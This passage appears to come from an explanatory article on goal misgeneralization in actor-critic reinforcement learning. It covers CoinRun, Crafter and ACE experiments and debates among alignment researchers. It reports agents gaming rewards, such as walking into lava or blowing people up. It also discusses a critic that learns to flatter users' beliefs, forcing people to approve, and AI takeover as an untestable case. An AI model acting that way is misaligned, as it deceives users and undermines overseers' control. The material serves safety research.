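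Langosco and colleagues trained an actor and a critic with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

To see what the critic had learned, the researchers gave it 950 images from four stages of a level: the beginning, the middle, the end and the area beyond the end. Only some of the images contained a coin. On average, the critic assigned a much higher value to images from the end than to those from the beginning or middle. Adding a coin made no significant difference at any stage.

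The higher value at the end isn't suspicious by itself, because in training the coin was nearer there. The evidence against the critic is that its values didn't depend on the coin. To see why training hadn't corrected this, compare two imaginary critics for an agent that never dies, using the experiment's discount factor of 0.999:

| Situation | Critic that values the coin | Critic that values the wall | Occurred in training? |
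|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps from a coin beside the wall | 9.5 | 9.5 | Yes |
| At the coin, 100 steps from the wall | 10 | 9.0 | No |
| At the wall, in a level with no coin | 0 | 10 | No |

The two critics give the same values on every training level, so the reward can't distinguish between them. Which one the network learns depends on what it can detect more easily.

Langosco and colleagues also measured how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output, and found that the wall mattered at least as much as the coin. The resulting maps are hard to interpret, though, and the researchers accept that the coin may have had some influence.

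### The actor didn't follow the critic

In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, but the agent kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it got that far. If the actor had been seeking high values, it would have stopped before the wall or come back.

The game rewarded the coin, the critic assigned higher value to the wall, and the actor went right. This mismatch was probably possible because PPO uses the critic only to train the actor. Going right had always worked in training, so the actor had never needed to learn where to stop. Anyone who used the critic's values to predict that the agent would stay at the wall would have been wrong. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor may also pursue the wrong goal even if the critic has learned the right one.

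Bootstrapping can also produce a misleading goal even when it works correctly. In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent earns a reward for opening chests and needs a key for each one. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting, and a correct value function would rise whenever the agent picked one up. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed the rewards and gained nothing. The researchers didn't examine the critic in this game, but the behavior is what we would expect if it still assigned value to keys the agent no longer needed.

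### Moving the coin during training

A little variety in the coin's position during training fixed most of the problem in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going to the coin in new places. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

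Shah and colleagues also tested the original agent with an invisible coin. The agent earned almost as much reward as it did when the coin was visible, so most of its successes in the changed levels came from bumping into the coin on the way to the end.

Variety helped less in a maze game, where the agent had to find cheese that was originally always in the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in larger and larger regions around that corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. All these experiments measured what the agent did, so they don't show whether the critic had begun to value the coin or the cheese.

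*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to correct a wrong goal. If the coin is away from the wall in 2% of levels, an agent that fails only in those levels still succeeds in 98% of them overall. Ordinary training maximizes the average return, which would rise only slightly if the failure were corrected. The paper proposes training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. This method was more robust, but agents sometimes still learned the wrong goal.

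A few human judgments of clean blue cups are therefore more useful than thousands more judgments of white ones. But it is hard to know in advance that color is what should vary.

### Asking a person to choose between two rewards

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to find the ambiguity automatically. They first trained their agent on levels with the coin at the end. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without reward, and saved images from the first 50 steps of each.

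An algorithm called ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards. One rewarded reaching the end of the level and the other rewarded reaching the coin. Both fitted the original rewards. The program could then show a person one high-scoring image for each candidate and ask which was right. After the person's choice, the agent practiced for 100,000 steps using the chosen reward. Armstrong and colleagues tested it on 50,000 new levels:

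| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple routine that always moves or jumps right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent trained on the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Agent trained on the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

One answer from a person raised the score by about 6 percentage points compared with averaging the candidates. It helped this much because the program had asked about the exact point the earlier rewards left unresolved.

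The comparison with the standard agent is less controlled, because that agent got no extra practice on the new levels. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to reproduce. And the question helps only if one of the candidates is right. If both had been wrong, the person could only have picked the less harmful one.

### Critics that learned more than a shortcut

Critics can learn something subtler than the position of a wall. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined the critic of a PPO agent trained for 10 billion steps in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements and gains or loses 0.1 when its health changes.

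The agent can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues made four versions of each game state, with and without the diamond and the pickaxe, and left everything else unchanged. They excluded states in which the agent could have made the pickaxe. The critic gave the highest value to the version with both items in 95.61% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. It also gave a higher value to a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, than to an unripe one in 99.31% of cases.

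The agent has no memory, so the same critic used the items the agent was carrying as a sign of how many achievements remained. When Naderi and colleagues swapped the items from early and late in an episode, the later set lowered the value in both settings in 89.1% of pairs. This shortcut works in normal play, but if someone gave the agent tools at the start, the critic would probably underrate its position, since the agent would still have most of its rewards to earn.

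Accurate values also led to behavior that the designers presumably didn't want. In 69.0% of 10,000 episodes, the agent ended the game by walking into lava. In 71.84% of those cases, the critic's value was negative just beforehand. Once few achievements were left, the agent was likely to lose health, and losing a point and regaining it later has a negative discounted value. Walking into lava ended the episode without a penalty. The critic's values seem to have been correct, so the fault lay in the reward. After the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped walking into lava and also got better at the two hardest tasks.

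Predicting such results is still a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in more than 100 ways and tested each in over 250 unfamiliar environments to find out how well the training process predicts which goal an agent will pursue.

### Skade: the critic learns to predict feedback

Researchers disagree about what all this means for more capable systems. Simon Skade, in *What Values May an AI Learn?*, imagines a chatbot whose critic learns from human ratings. A separate network predicts how the user will reply, and the critic can read that network's internal signals. Skade's argument has four premises:

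1. Training makes the critic better at predicting people's ratings, including the mistaken ones.
2. Of two functions that predict the ratings about equally well, training is more likely to find the one that is simpler for a network.
3. The AI looks for outputs and plans that the critic rates highly.
4. Nobody can test the AI in a situation where it could take over from people, because a failure there would be impossible to correct.

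Skade concludes that we have to predict how the critic's values will generalize to that situation, and that we shouldn't expect them to match what people wanted.

Honesty is Skade's main example. Suppose the chatbot makes 100 statements. The user believes 90 true ones, doubts 5 true ones and believes 5 false ones. A critic that rates statements by their truth predicts 90 of the user's ratings correctly, while one that rates them by what the user believes predicts all 100. Rating by belief is about as simple as rating by truth, because the other network already needs to represent the user's beliefs. Further training therefore favors telling users what they already think.

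Skade accepts that current language models are different. They are first trained on human text, which probably helps make them mostly nice, although further reinforcement learning may weaken that effect. So the argument applies most directly to future systems whose critics learn from scratch.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, disputes the idea that an AI would spend much of its time in untested situations. In a discussion of *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that an AI which keeps learning gets feedback on each new situation, so the situation stops being new. Byrnes makes exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the AI deliberately avoids. A takeover would be irreversible, so the objection doesn't apply to Skade's central case. It does weaken the argument about ordinary mistakes, if someone judges the new situations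 correctly.

But more feedback isn't always safer. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, also by Byrnes, describes a choice between two dangers. An AI that keeps adjusting its values to feedback may learn to exploit flaws in the feedback, for example by forcing people to approve. If the adjustment stops early, the AI has to extend its existing values to situations the feedback never covered. Skade mentions stopping the critic's training early as one possible remedy.

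Readers of Skade's post also disagreed about how much a critic can learn from ratings. One argued that a single number carries far less information than a camera image, so a critic is unlikely to learn rich concepts from ratings. Another replied that ratings can convey a lot over a whole training run if a capable judge applies detailed criteria.

### Herd: the critic is a place to put human preferences

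Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain's reward system, is more hopeful about critics. Herd cites evidence that dopamine signals in animals work much like a critic's TD errors, and suggests that human preferences, even for abstract things such as freedom, come from the same kind of system. A capable AI might also use a critic to rate the outcomes of its plans. Its preferences would then be concentrated in one part of the system, where people could read the critic's output and adjust its weights. For example, once the AI had learned what human flourishing is, its developers could activate that concept and raise the value the critic gives it.

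Naderi and colleagues' results give some support to the claim that people can interpret a critic. But the researchers tested concepts they already knew to look for, and they could work out the right answers from the rules of Crafter.

The permeable wall in CoinRun is evidence against the claim that the critic determines behavior. Changing that critic's values after training would not have changed the agent's behavior, because the actor no longer used them. Herd's proposal better fits an AI that consults its critic whenever it makes a plan. *Reward Function Design* says that actor-critic systems doing complex planning generally check a plan against the learned critic, not the original reward. That would make the critic a good place to intervene, but an error in it would also affect every plan.

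A commenter raised a related problem, using heroin as an example. A person's reward system would respond strongly to the drug, yet most people don't want to take it. The commenter argued that this preference is stored in the actor because of the person's history, so the critic alone doesn't contain everything we would call the person's values. Herd replied that the critic trained the actor and also rates the consequences people foresee, such as addiction. On this view, the actor's preferences still come from the critic, apart from errors in how the actor generalizes. CoinRun shows that those errors can be large.

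Herd doesn't present the critic as a complete solution. Developers would still have to find the right concepts inside the network, decide what to ask for, and keep the values from changing later.

### Armstrong: an agent can notice and correct the error

Stuart Armstrong, who led the ACE study, starts from the premise that concepts can break down in new situations. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he compares this with physicists' discovery that the ether, a substance once thought to carry light, didn't exist. He also assumes that the new situations contain evidence of the breakdown, and that an agent can use this evidence to form other interpretations of its reward, then ask a person or act cautiously.

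Armstrong illustrated the idea with a small game. The player has to drill through obstacles to get people safely off the right side of the screen. A yellow score bar grows with each rescue. The player can also blow people up, which makes a large yellow frowning face appear over the score bar as a warning.

A reward model learned from recordings of good play, but it mostly learned to detect growth in the yellow bar. It therefore gave the yellow face a higher reward than a rescue, and the agent learned to blow everyone up. The correction then took three steps:

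1. The program compared the agent's high-scoring images with the high-scoring images in the recordings. A classifier told them apart almost immediately.
2. The program labeled the agent's high-scoring images as low-scoring and trained a new reward model.
3. A new agent trained on this model and saved nearly everyone.

No person gave any new labels, but a high score for an unfamiliar event isn't always an error, as Armstrong acknowledges. The agent may have found a better way to do what people want. An agent that rejected every such discovery would be as limited as a pessimistic offline learner.

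The corrected reward model also hadn't learned what a rescue was. A reader who reran the experiment edited the images so that the bar grew without a rescue, and the model scored these 0.58 before the correction and 0.60 after it. Rescues in which the bar stayed still scored close to 0 both times. The correction had taught the model to reject explosions, but the model still treated the bar's growth as the sign of success. Adding as few as 40 edited images of rescues with a motionless bar, labeled as successes, started to change this. The reader concluded that negative examples can remove a particular exploit but can't teach the missing concept.

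Armstrong's approach would address Skade's concern only if the warning came before an irreversible action. In the game, the agent could blow people up thousands of times before the program checked the results.

### Four tests and what they miss

Developers can check a critic in several ways, and each detects only some of the errors:

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled returns | Leakage, overestimation and value flattening | Errors in the rewards themselves |
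| Fresh human labels at high-value states | Situations that the critic overrates | Situations it underrates, and mistakes that people repeat |
| Disagreement among critics | Questions that the labels leave open | Errors that all the critics share |
| Retraining with scrambled labels | Whether the labels had any effect | Whether the critic learned the right concept from them |

The developer can check the critic against sampled returns by running the policy many times from the same state and comparing the average return with the critic's value. If the critic predicts an 80% chance of success and only 50 of 100 runs succeed, its estimate is too high, since chance alone would rarely cause so large a gap.

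This tests propagation but not meaning. Let V̂ be the critic's value and V_r the exact value under the rewards that the program uses. The critic's total error is

V̂ − V_m = (V̂ − V_r) + (V_r − V_m)

Sampled returns average to V_r, so comparing the critic with them measures only the first bracket. If the program rewards white cups instead of clean ones, V_r contains the same mistake as the critic. When the robot shelves a clean blue cup, the program gives a reward of 0, so the critic's prediction of 0 appears to have no error.

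The coin is the only reward in CoinRun, so the value function estimates the discounted probability of completing the level, as *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) explains. A value function that relies only on the wall can estimate that probability well on the training levels. Sampled returns from levels where the coin is away from the wall would reveal the problem, but only because the game automatically gives the correct reward there. If the rewards came from human labels, someone would have to judge the new episodes.

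The same limit applies to evidence that a critic generalizes well. Shan and colleagues suggest that their generative critic stays reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, while an ordinary critic gets worse. But reliability here means predicting an answer checker's score, which may not reflect what people want.

**Fresh human labels** are the most direct of the four tests of meaning, but this test can require many of them. People can judge the outcomes that the critic rates highest. Overrated outcomes collect there because the policy is trained to reach whatever the critic rates highly. If 1% of these outcomes are bad, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing none of the bad ones. With 300 labels, the chance falls to 5%.

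The sample should also include some low-value states, because otherwise nobody will notice that the critic gives clean blue cups a value of 0. Even then, people may repeat their original mistakes. In Skade's example, a user who believed a false statement the first time will probably approve it again, unless the developer provides better evidence or more time to check.

**Disagreement among critics.** Several critics can learn from the same labels, starting from different random weights. Where their values differ, the labels may not determine the right value, and the program can ask a person. Shah and colleagues discuss this approach and note that a program that acts only when all the critics agree may be too cautious to be useful, while one that averages their values depends on how much weight each interpretation of the labels gets.

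The test works only if the critics make different mistakes. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traced an apparent preference for shape to the color channel the network happened to use to detect its goal, and suggested that such preferences can vary with the random starting weights. Training several networks could reveal that kind of ambiguity. But in CoinRun, agents with different starting weights consistently ignored the coin, so their critics might well agree with one another. ACE looks for interpretations that differ, so it doesn't rely on chance to produce them.

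Asking for help at the right moment is also difficult. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents call on a supervisor in unfamiliar situations. Help consistently improved the results, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask did so only after they had made mistakes.

A developer can shuffle the human labels among the recorded episodes, retrain from the start, and compare the result with the original system on held-out real labels. If the system trained on shuffled labels does just as well, the human labels contributed little. This test can expose the survival instinct, in which a pessimistic learner behaves well whatever the rewards are.

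Shuffling the labels may change fewer of them than it seems to. If 90% of the episodes are successes, an average of 82% of all episodes keep the same label, because most successes swap labels with other successes. The developer could reverse the labels as a stronger check.

A large drop in performance shows that the labels mattered, but not what the critic learned from them. If the game gave its reward in randomly chosen episodes, neither the coin nor the wall would predict the reward any longer. A critic would then do worse whether it had learned to value the coin or the wall.
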